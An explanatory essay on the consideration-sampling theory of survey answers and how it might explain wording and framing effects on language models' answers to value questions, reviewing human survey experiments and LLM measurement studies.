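# Language model answers as samples of the considerations a prompt makes salient

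## What is the consideration-sampling account?

Researchers find that large language models' answers to questions of value, such as whether abortion is justifiable, which patient a hospital should treat first, or whether a website should delete a post, often depend on the wording. The consideration-sampling account is one explanation. It holds that an answer combines a sample of the reasons available to the model, weighted towards those that the context has made salient. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed this idea to explain how people answer opinion polls.

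Suppose, as an illustration, that someone asks a model whether moderators should remove a user's post. One version of the prompt presents the post as unsafe for people. Another presents the same post as a contested idea that raises an open debate. The model recommends removal in the first case and leaving the post up in the second. (The two descriptions follow an example by Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*; the answers are hypothetical.)

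According to the consideration-sampling account, a model learns reasons both for and against restricting posts during training, such as that posts can get people hurt and that people should be free to argue. The word "unsafe" in a prompt makes reasons about harm more likely to enter the answer, and "open debate" makes reasons about freedom more likely to enter it. The model's verdict depends on the mix of reasons that enter the answer.

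On a trait account, the model has a stable value, personality trait or utility (a number for how strongly the model favours an outcome). Each answer is a noisy measurement of it, like a bathroom scale that shows slightly different weights for the same person. If the model weighs safety and free expression about equally, a small change in wording can change which one an answer favours. Averaging over many wordings would still recover the underlying balance between them.

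On a simulator account, the model infers what kind of text it is continuing and answers as a fitting character would. The phrase "unsafe for people" suggests a site's safety team and "contested idea" suggests an opinion column, so the model would answer as a safety officer in one case and a columnist in the other, and the two may well disagree. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a version of this view, arguing that models learn to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users normally talk to.

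The changed answer fits all three accounts, so we need further evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the answer changes back when the prompt keeps its official tone but also mentions free speech.

### The basic terms

Zaller and Feldman define a consideration as "a reason for favoring one side of an issue rather than another". Their example is a person who thinks of Pentagon waste while answering a question about defence spending. A consideration's salience is how likely the respondent is to draw on it when answering.

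Ambivalence means holding considerations on both sides of a question. An ambivalent person may have strong reasons in each direction, unlike someone with no opinion. The account depends on ambivalence because if every available consideration points the same way, any sample of them gives the same answer, and changing their salience should not affect it. Response instability means giving different answers to the same question when it is asked again with nothing relevant changed.

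A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same question differently. Priming keeps the question the same but makes an idea more salient by mentioning it beforehand. For example, a prompt could ask a model to list the harms of online abuse before asking whether moderators should remove the post.

Two wordings of a prompt may not ask the same question. Telling a model that a post is unsafe arguably gives it new information about the post, and changing the answer would then be an ordinary use of evidence. Hwang and colleagues tried to rule this out by having a language model grade whether their rewrites kept the facts. The grades were high, and they correlated with human ratings at 0.62 to 0.81. Still, "harmful ideology" and "contested idea" do not obviously state the same fact.

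Gain and loss wordings make a cleaner comparison. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the models chose a safe option more often when the prompt described outcomes as lives saved than as lives lost. Two of the six models still showed gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings when they could open cards with more information. However, it is harder to say which considerations "saved" makes salient that "lost" does not.

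An "expressed value" is a value shown in what a model says or chooses, whether or not anything stable underlies it.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works from a prompt, which usually contains the question, some instructions and any earlier conversation. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as

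$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. It replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "remove" 60% and "keep" 40%, then at a temperature of 1 about four in ten repeats produce "keep". A temperature of 0.5 changes the split to about 69–31, and a temperature of 2 changes it to about 55–45. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is "remove" every time. Perfect repeatability at temperature 0 is therefore poor evidence of a firm value, because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split would both give the same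 answer every time.

This random draw of tokens is different from the sampling in the account's name, though the two are easy to confuse. If the account is right, considerations affect the answer earlier, in the computation that produces the 60 and the 40.

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles and websites. The result is a base model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, point out that this text comes from a vast number of people, so a model's responses may mix their perspectives. Ambivalence is plausible from the start because arguments for and against removing the post both appear many times in the training data.

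In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and give the sorts of answers they prefer, typically using example dialogues and feedback on the model's responses. This stage can shift the model's answers to a value question toward one side, or teach the model to decline the question.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning trace becomes part of the context, so the final answer depends on both the trace and the prompt. Random sampling of words may determine which reasons the model writes down, so sampling words can also mean sampling considerations. The evidence is mixed on whether a trace brings in reasons that a framing left out. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* cites a 2026 finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But when Hwang and colleagues asked three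 small open models to give a rationale before deciding, framing changed their decisions more often than when they gave none.

### How researchers measure expressed values

Rating scales come directly from surveys of people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, including one that asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Scales are easy to score and allow comparison with human respondents, but they fail when a model declines to answer. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt tested.

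Forced choice makes the model pick one of two options, such as removing the post or leaving it up. This gets an answer where a scale might attract a cautious middle score, but it hides ambivalence, because a model that leans 55–45 will usually give the same answer as one that leans 95–5. Researchers can recover some of the lost detail by asking many times or by reading the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its first token. Ma and colleagues caution that different ways of extracting an answer can disagree, so the most likely first letter may not match the choice the model goes on to write.

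Free text is closest to how people use these systems, and it can include considerations on both sides. It then has to be scored, and Ye and colleagues describe doing this by keyword, with human raters and with a second language model, each with its own errors. They also review studies in which the same model expressed different values or political opinions in free text than under forced choice. A value measured in only one format is best treated as provisional until another format gives the same result.

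### What "the answer changed" can mean

Some answers change between repeats of the same prompt because sampling at a temperature above zero is random. This variation is often smaller than one might expect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on models' tendency to agree with users, 82.7% of question-model pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws, including 12 with the options in reverse order. A wording experiment that samples each version only once cannot separate random variation from an effect of the wording.

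Other changes are format artefacts, in which the answer depends on a feature of the layout that is irrelevant to the issue. The standard example is a preference for whichever option is labelled A. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) covers six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Reordering the multiple-choice options substantially changed all six models' choices, while paraphrasing the prompt mostly had no effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) similarly found that changing the labels or order of the options shifted the measured values more than other changes to the prompt template did.

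The artefact can also favour the last option. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

Repeating a question does not remove a format artefact. If a model picks option A 60% of the time regardless of its content, and "remove" is option A, a thousand repeats will give a precise but wrong estimate that the model favours removal. Counterbalancing corrects this by asking the question with the options in every order and combining the results, so that the 60% and the 40% average out to no preference. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction in statistical terms. Averaging over repeats and prompt variants reduces random error, but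 it does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method.

The consideration-sampling account is meant to explain the third kind of change, a directional shift caused by the prompt. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting task in two logically equivalent wordings and ran each prompt twenty times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed instrumental aims and in 68.8% when it stressed cooperation. Chance variation between repeats cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, nor can a fixed preference for the letter B, since the letter was the same in both wordings.

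Most shifts are smaller, and interpreting them depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Hwang and colleagues first asked a model the same question repeatedly, swapping the option labels in half of the cases, and took the majority answer as its preference. They then retold the scenario in language that favoured the values behind the other option. Three small open models switched in 36 to 47% of cases.

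That figure overstates the effect, because a model that is nearly indifferent between the options may switch after any rewording. Paraphrases that favoured neither side flipped 18 to 22% of choices. The difference, roughly 15 to 26 percentage points depending on the model, is a better estimate of the effect of the value-laden language. More vivid descriptions of an option flipped 9 to 17% of choices, no more than the neutral paraphrases did, so they show no framing effect beyond what rewording alone produces.

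Sensitivity to wording without any clear direction thus sits awkwardly between random variation and a directional shift, and studies often fold it into a single figure. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), answers differed between prompts by more than sampling noise alone would produce for nearly all models. Even so, the prompt typically accounted for only 1 to 20% of the variance in how often one item beat another. Nguyen and Ahmad go further and treat all such sensitivity as noise. For each model and question they compute

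$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of answers over ten repeats of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread over thirty rewordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the average answers of different models. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences between models that the survey is supposed to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

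Yet part of this "noise" had a direction. The rewordings came in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and both the friendly and the combative prompts moved the models, on average, towards more secular and self-expressive answers. This shift is an error to remove if the aim is to place a model on a map of world cultures, but the consideration-sampling account needs to explain it. That is hard because neither friendliness nor combativeness supplies an obvious reason for taking one side of a moral question.

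## How does the account explain people's survey answers?

Zaller and Feldman wanted to explain why people so often contradict themselves in opinion polls. In January and June 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, an American survey programme, asked the same people about relations with Russia and about the level of government services. Only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. According to Zaller and Feldman, studies with three or five rounds of interviews suggest that almost all of this instability is random rather than the result of genuine changes of mind.

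### No attitude, or a badly measured one?

Political scientists already had two explanations for people's survey answers. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. He thought these people politely pick an option more or less at random when an interviewer asks, while everyone else has a real attitude and repeats it.

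Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed the inconsistency to vague questions. On this trait account of people, someone may have a settled view of public spending and still hesitate between a 4 and a 5 on a seven-point scale, or wonder which services the interviewer means. Achen estimated how much error this vagueness adds, applied the estimate to the main earlier study, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

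The two explanations differ on whose answers should be unstable. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, describes a test that Achen proposed. If vague questions cause the instability, it should appear in everyone, including people who follow politics closely, but if some kind of confusion causes it, it should appear mainly among the less informed. Achen found almost no difference between the groups. Later researchers with richer data usually found that political knowledge explains some of the randomness but not all of it, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

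Zaller and Feldman thought both explanations left out the important part. Measurement error typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers to an attitude question, and nobody had said what it consisted of. They found a better clue in Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 Americans about equality. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He believed the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Sartori clearly had opinions, so Converse's explanation does not fit him. Achen's does not fit well either, because a clearer question would not have settled the conflict between Sartori's opinions.

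### Three axioms and four steps

Zaller and Feldman built their theory on three axioms:

- **Ambivalence:** most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- **Response:** people answer by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment.
- **Accessibility:** chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, and people are somewhat more likely to draw on those they have thought about recently.

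In a later essay, Zaller gives the example of someone who wants public services but hates paying for them. This person might favour cuts in mid-April, when American income tax is due, but oppose them a few months later, just after a news report about teacher layoffs. Both answers are sincere, and the person's mix of considerations need not have changed in between.

The number of considerations behind an answer can vary. A person who has thought hard about an issue may average several. Someone who rarely thinks about it, and has to get through a long list of questions quickly, may have only one in mind and answer from that. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman leaned towards a single dominant consideration as the usual case, but by 1992 they allowed for either.

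Averaging is only one part of answering a question. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divided the process into four steps. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and reports the judgment by choosing one of the options.

When someone is asked about abortion, the interpretation step is working out which attitude the question concerns. The wording then affects which beliefs the respondent retrieves. A question about abortion as birth control may bring up different beliefs from one about a threat to the mother's life. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents the most accessible beliefs, which they stress need not be the most important ones. Their description is close to Zaller and Feldman's accessibility axiom.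 At the judgment step, the respondent decides how far each belief counts for or against, weights it and combines it with the rest, perhaps by averaging. The respondent may then edit the result before reporting it, to stay consistent with earlier answers or to avoid embarrassment.

Editing matters because it can look exactly like a change in salience. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37%, while a *Washington Post* poll put it at 23%. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told people they were taking part in a study of Black Americans' attitudes. Zaller and Feldman favor the explanation that this made race more salient when people judged Reagan. They concede that the result would not support their theory if people knowingly misreported their views to avoid embarrassment. It is impossible to tell from the two polls which of these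 happened.

The two pairs of authors also disagree about whether people have settled attitudes on the questions they answer. Zaller and Feldman deny that most people have a "true attitude" on a typical survey question. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat attitudes as structures in long-term memory, which may be quite stable even though the process of answering from them is unreliable. They add that people with well-formed attitudes sometimes skip the sampling and retrieve an overall judgment they have already formed. So answers could depend on a sample of considerations even if people also have more settled attitudes.

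### How much instability should sampling produce?

Zaller and Feldman imagine a person with 80% of their considerations on the liberal side of an issue and 20% on the conservative side. If this person answers from one consideration drawn at random, they give the liberal answer 80% of the time. The chance of giving the same answer in two separate interviews is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The person has a 64% chance of giving two liberal answers and a 4% chance of giving two conservative ones. The remaining 32% of the time, the two answers differ and the person appears to have changed their mind.

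The calculation extends to larger samples. If all considerations carry equal weight and the question has two options, averaging an odd number of them amounts to taking the majority. With $n$ independent draws and a share $q$ of considerations on the liberal side, the chance of a liberal answer is

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

and the chance of giving the same answer twice is $P_n^2 + (1-P_n)^2$. For the 80/20 person, three draws give a liberal answer 90% of the time and the same answer twice 81% of the time. Five draws raise these figures to 94% and 89%. This is why Zaller and Feldman expect people who follow politics to be steadier: they have more considerations at hand when the question comes.

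Larger samples make answers more consistent, but much less so when a person's considerations are closely balanced. If the considerations are split 60/40, drawing five instead of one raises the chance of giving the same answer twice only from 52% to 57%. If they are split evenly, the chance stays at 50% however many the person draws.

Salience changes the odds of drawing each consideration. Suppose that, after a news story, people are twice as likely to draw any given conservative consideration as any given liberal one. The conservative share of draws then rises from 20% to 33% for the 80/20 person and from 50% to 67% for an evenly split person, but stays at zero for someone with only liberal considerations. The theory therefore predicts that ambivalent people should react most to changes in context.

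This theory and Achen's both predict answers that fluctuate around a stable centre, so instability alone cannot show that this theory is better. Researchers who favour measurement error have found that pattern repeatedly. Zaller accepts a finding by Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder that people's attitudes look much more stable after averaging over many survey items. That finding fits both theories, because a large enough sample of anyone's considerations would also average out near its centre. The theories differ on what the fluctuations depend on. If Zaller and Feldman are right, answers should vary with the thoughts people have while answering.

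### What did people have in mind?

To learn which considerations came to mind, researchers have to ask people what they were thinking. Zaller and Feldman derive seventeen predictions from their axioms, but most concern effects that other researchers had already found, such as question-order effects. Explaining known results is weaker evidence for the account than predicting new ones. They tested five of the predictions on new data from the 1987 National Election Studies pilot study.

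Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and 360 in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more services or spend less, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans. A random half of the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half received "stop-and-think" probes before they answered. On job guarantees, for example, the interviewer asked what came to mind about the government ensuring a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. Coders recorded which side, if any, each remark favoured, and disagreed in 10 to 15% of cases.

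People who knew more about politics generally made more remarks, as the theory predicts. The evidence that people have more to say about issues that concern them was more mixed. Black respondents raised more considerations than white respondents about aid to Black Americans, but unemployed people raised no more than others about job guarantees.

Zaller and Feldman counted people as ambivalent if, over the two interviews, they made remarks on opposing sides, made a single remark that acknowledged both sides, or said something like "That's a tough question". Among those who explained themselves after answering, 36 to 48% were ambivalent, depending on the issue. Among those given the stop-and-think probes, about 75% were.

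The choice between these figures matters because the ambivalence axiom is about *most* people. Zaller and Feldman think the lower range is an underestimate, since people who explain a choice mainly give the reasons that led to it. That seems right, but the higher figure could easily be an overestimate, because an interviewer who asks about guaranteed living standards and then about self-reliance is almost asking for a remark in favour of each.

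The balance of people's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.70 on average when the remarks came after the answer and about 0.40 when they came before. The larger figure is weaker evidence because people who have just chosen a side may be defending their choice. The 0.40 figure avoids that problem, and errors in recording the answers may have lowered it. It still does not show that the thoughts caused the answers, as Zaller and Feldman acknowledge. Someone who already had a firm opinion would probably also think of things that support it.

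### Do mixed considerations make answers unstable?

If people answer from a sample of their considerations, those with mixed considerations should change their answers more often. Zaller and Feldman scored the consistency of each person's remarks across both interviews as

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{|L - C|}{L + C + A}$$

where $L$, $C$ and $A$ are the numbers of liberal, conservative and ambivalent remarks. A score of 1 means that every remark favoured the same side, and a score of 0 means an even split. The table gives the share of people who repeated their answer in June, among those who explained themselves after answering, with the number of people in brackets.

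| Consistency of remarks | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (7) | 59% (11) | 57% (7) |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 80% (20) | 70% (25) | 71% (19) |
| 0.51 to 0.99 | 77% (15) | 78% (16) | 80% (15) |
| 1 | 91% (63) | 87% (54) | 96% (71) |

The evenly split groups are tiny, but the overall trend is the same on all three issues. The trend was weaker with the stop-and-think probes, where the share of people who repeated their answer on job guarantees rose from 63% to 88%. On government services, people with perfectly consistent remarks repeated their answer less often than those with slightly mixed ones (73% against 80%).

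Pure averaging predicts that evenly divided people will repeat their answer half the time and perfectly consistent people will always repeat it. The observed relationship between consistency and repeating an answer was weaker than this. Zaller and Feldman attribute the difference mainly to coding errors, and they have some evidence, since the relationship was weakest for the questions with the most uncodable remarks.

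A more serious problem with the table is that people made their remarks after they answered. If someone chooses the liberal option in May and the conservative option in June for no reason, and defends each choice when the interviewer asks, their remarks will be inconsistent because their answers changed, which is the reverse of what the theory claims. The stop-and-think results are less open to this objection, but they are also weaker.

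Zaller and Feldman found that consistency within a single interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would change, with either kind of probe. This is awkward for the simplest version of the theory, which implies that it should have some predictive power. A person whose considerations all point one way can never produce a mixed sample, so anyone who makes opposing remarks in May should be more likely than average to switch by June.

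Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that people often do not notice that their own views conflict. In May, one teacher told the interviewer emphatically that the country faced an educational crisis and that the government needed to spend more. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once the teacher saw the question as being about schools, or about bloated government, that view kept the other from coming to mind.

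This is plausible, but it changes the theory. Considerations would come to mind in bundles rather than one at a time, and the choice of bundle would happen largely at Tourangeau and Rasinski's interpretation step. Zaller and Feldman say in a footnote that their results point to interpretation as the more important source of instability. Drawing five considerations from the same bundle would also make answers little more stable than drawing one. In the extreme case, where all five always favor the same side, the 80/20 person would repeat their answer only 68% of the time, instead of 89%.

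Another finding fits the theory less well. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman reported that people's answers were more stable than the remarks that supposedly underlay them. Among people who explained themselves after answering, the May and June answers on government services correlated at 0.58, but the balance of their remarks correlated at only 0.35. The same was true of the other two issues and of the stop-and-think group. There are two possible explanations, and the pilot data are consistent with both. People may have been partly recalling an overall verdict they had formed earlier, or a few hastily transcribed remarks may be a poor record of what someone was thinking.

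### Does thinking first make answers steadier?

The theory predicts that people who call more considerations to mind will give more reliable answers. The stop-and-think probes were supposed to produce this effect. They did bring out more remarks, about 3.7 per question compared with 2.9, but Zaller and Feldman list the prediction as "Not confirmed", the only one of the seventeen with that label.

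They tested it in two ways. One was to check whether thinking first brought people's answers closer to their general views on social welfare. Among the 40% who knew most about politics, it did, and the effect of ideology on answers was twice as large in the stop-and-think group. Among the 40% who knew least, thinking first brought no improvement and possibly a decline.

The other test was whether people gave the same answers in June as in May, and here the prediction failed. Zaller and Feldman compared the two groups on three issues at three levels of political knowledge. The correlation between the May and June answers was lower in the stop-and-think group in eight of the nine comparisons. Among the least knowledgeable people, it was 0.45 in that group and 0.68 in the other on job guarantees, and 0.53 and 0.79 on aid to Black Americans.

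A flaw in the design may explain some of this. Interviewers offered an explicit "no interest" option to the other group but not to the stop-and-think group. Among the least knowledgeable people, 38% of the group offered the option gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the stop-and-think group. Many of the people most likely to give unstable answers were therefore missing from the first group's results.

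But Zaller and Feldman do not dismiss the result, because the psychologist Tim Wilson and colleagues had found something similar in experiments. Asking people to explain their attitudes made their reports less reliable, especially if they knew little about the subject. Wilson argues that people who have to give reasons draw too heavily on thoughts and too little on feelings. Their sample of considerations may be larger, but it underrepresents feelings, and a larger sample is steadier only if it represents the whole mix.

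Zaller and Feldman point out that this explanation still assumes that answers depend on whatever is at the top of a person's head. They are right, but this also makes the theory harder to test, because it can explain opposite results. If extra thought makes people's answers more stable, the explanation is that they sampled more considerations, and if it makes them less stable, that they sampled the wrong ones. To make predictions with the theory, researchers need a way to tell in advance which considerations a given prompt will bring to mind.

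A follow-up study, *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990), came closer to doing this by supplying the considerations directly. It compared bare questions with versions that included a short argument for each side. The question about drug testing at work, for example, mentioned both the harm done by illegal drugs and the invasion of workers' privacy. Across five issues, adding the arguments made answers about 14% more stable between interviews. This effect was only just statistically significant, and most of the evidence came from a question about the B-2 bomber, where the average change in people's answers fell by 32%. On the death penalty, where answers were already very stable, the arguments made them slightly less stable.

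Zaller also tested whether the extra length alone made answers more stable. He used a third version of the drug-testing question that was long but contained no arguments, which gave people time to think but no new ideas. Answers to it moved by an average of 0.50 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.52 for the bare question and 0.41 for the version with arguments. The differences are small, but they suggest that any benefit comes from the arguments.

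The arguments did not help everyone. People who called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative changed their answers by an average of only 0.06 points on the bare questions, compared with 0.36 points when the questions included arguments. The group was small, but Zaller had found the same pattern in an earlier study of students.

This is surprising, because a single opposing argument should affect people with one-sided considerations the least. Zaller guesses that they normally just pick the option that matches their ideology, and that the arguments made them consider the issue on its merits. If so, some of the most stable answers in a survey do not come from sampling considerations about the issue.

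## How well does the account hold up in human framing experiments?

In repeated interviews, researchers have to guess which considerations came to mind. Experiments on framing and question order partly solve this, because researchers choose which ideas to raise and then compare randomly assigned groups. In the best-known example, from 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

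Zaller and Feldman count this as evidence for their theory because, on their account, the earlier question brought a new consideration to mind and that changed people's answers. Noise cannot plausibly explain a 36-point gap, but something other than salience could have caused it.

### Who changes their answer?

Question-order experiments support the prediction that context affects ambivalent people most. In *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, Tourangeau, Rasinski and colleagues (1989) asked 1,174 people about six issues, each time after either two related questions or two neutral ones. The related questions had more effect on people who said the issue was important to them and their beliefs about it were mixed. According to Zaller and Feldman, this group's answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, while other people's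 answers did not shift.

The people who cared about an issue were the easiest to sway, possibly because a prime can only make a consideration salient if the person already has it, and people who have never cared about an issue probably have few. People can also care strongly about an issue and still be torn over it. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, ran 27 experiments in national surveys to test the common assumption that strong attitudes resist changes in wording and context. Zaller and Feldman cite the results as evidence that these changes affect all types of respondents.

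A Chicago survey from 1987 gives some evidence that primes work through considerations people already hold. Interviewers asked about either Cuba or Vietnam before asking about American aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith split the respondents by how far they agreed with the statements about Vietnam. Support for aid was lower after the Vietnam questions than after the Cuba questions, by 19 points among those who mostly agreed and by 9 points among those who mostly disagreed. The researchers who ran the survey generally reported no differences of this kind, so the finding is less secure than the overall effect.

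Smith also looked at an experiment in which people answered six questions about alienation, such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, before rating their confidence in major companies. Among people who gave three alienated answers out of six, 10% had a great deal of confidence when the alienation questions came first, compared with 33% when the confidence question came first. Among people who gave no alienated answers, the figures were 52% and 40%. The account can explain both results, since the same topic brings up different considerations in different people, and those in the middle have the most balanced mix. However, each group had fewer than 120 people. Smith suspected that the middle group contained many people with no real opinion, but found only weak evidence for this.

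Effects like these are also fairly rare. Smith checked 358 questions that appeared in different contexts in the 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Fourteen showed a statistically significant difference, and Smith judged that about six of these were real. Using these results and an earlier search, Smith estimated that unplanned order effects occur in perhaps one of every 40 to 60 questions. This estimate is probably too low, because surveys usually keep closely related questions together in a fixed order. Still, if most people are ambivalent on most issues, the account needs to explain why so many changes of context make no detectable difference.

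### Salience or consistency?

The reporters experiment has another explanation. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute results of this kind to a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will find it awkward to turn Russian reporters away.

The earlier question makes fairness salient, and fairness is a consideration in Zaller and Feldman's sense, but it favours whichever answer the person has just given about the other side. In a later version of the experiment that Smith examined, asking about communist reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who wanted to keep the communists out. In that group, 22% would let American reporters into Russia when the communist question came first, compared with 40% when the American question came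 first. (The groups are not perfectly comparable, because the order also affects how many people want to keep the communists out.) Smith found a similar pattern in eight of ten experiments, where the effect occurred wholly or mainly among people who had given a particular earlier answer.

Mentioning a topic is often not enough to shift answers. When an earlier question does shift them, people may be drawing on an idea it made salient, or they may be deliberately keeping their answers consistent, which is editing rather than retrieval in Tourangeau and Rasinski's four steps. The two are hard to tell apart when the earlier answer is itself what comes to mind.

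Unlike salience alone, the fairness explanation predicts that question order should matter only if people would otherwise treat the two sides differently. Stark and colleagues tested this with a pair of questions from 1947 about whether businesses and labour unions should be free to fund political campaigns. In the original poll, support for business contributions rose from 14% to 24% when the union question came first. In surveys between 2013 and 2015, the same order raised support by about 4 to 6 points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people favoured unions over businesses. The order had no significant effect in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where people rated the two about equally.

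### When a prime pushes answers away

Some primes have the opposite effect to what salience would predict. In 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she wanted no more children. Only 48% agreed when they were first asked about abortion in a case where the baby was likely to have a serious birth defect. Most people see a birth defect as a good reason to allow abortion, so making it salient should have increased support.

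One explanation is contrast. Not wanting another child may look like a weak reason next to a serious birth defect, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Another is subtraction, in which people assume the interviewer would not ask about the same thing twice, so they exclude birth defects from the second question. Subtraction looks unlikely, because when other researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects.

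The contrast explanation also has problems. Stark and colleagues reasoned that contrast should occur only where people think a birth defect is a much better reason for abortion than not wanting more children. But in Denmark and Norway, where people accepted both reasons at similar rates, asking about the birth defect first still lowered support for abortion for a married woman who wants no more children by about 10 points. Smith found that the American effect was just as large among people who rejected abortion even for birth defects. Smith suggests that the first question changes how people interpret the second, because after reading about a special circumstance they realise that the married woman has none.

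If Smith is right, the effect comes from how people interpret the question, and Zaller and Feldman's axioms do not cover it. Zaller and Feldman could add that a prime sometimes changes a question's meaning instead of supplying a reason, but their theory would then fit a shift in either direction, just as it can fit either result of extra thought.

### The disease problem

The most famous framing experiment is poor evidence for the account. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600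 deaths. Only 22% chose the certain option, even though the outcomes were the same for both groups.

Neither version contains a reason that the other lacks. Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved, and that losses work the same way with a minus sign. The certain option then wins when the prompt describes gains:

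$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \quad > \quad \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2$$

The gamble wins when the prompt describes losses:

$$-\sqrt{400} = -20 \quad < \quad -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3$$

Changing the reference point is enough to reverse the choice, even for someone who has the same considerations in mind both times. "Saved" may make people think of survivors and "die" may make them think of deaths, but this adds nothing to the prediction, since prospect theory already gives the direction of the effect. Zaller and Feldman cite Tversky and Kahneman's framing research to support the idea that a single consideration can dominate a choice, but the research is only consistent with that idea and does not test it.

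### Accessibility or weight?

The account should explain frames that stress different reasons much more easily. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. People who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan.

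The account predicts this result, but Nelson and colleagues also measured how the stories produced it. The stories changed how important people thought public order was, but not how accessible the ideas of free speech and public order were relative to each other. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results.

An attitude can be written as

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

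where $v_i$ is positive if consideration $i$ favours the rally and negative if it opposes it, and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts. In the sampling account, context changes which considerations enter the sum. Nelson and colleagues' results suggest that a frame can leave the same considerations in the sum and change their weights.

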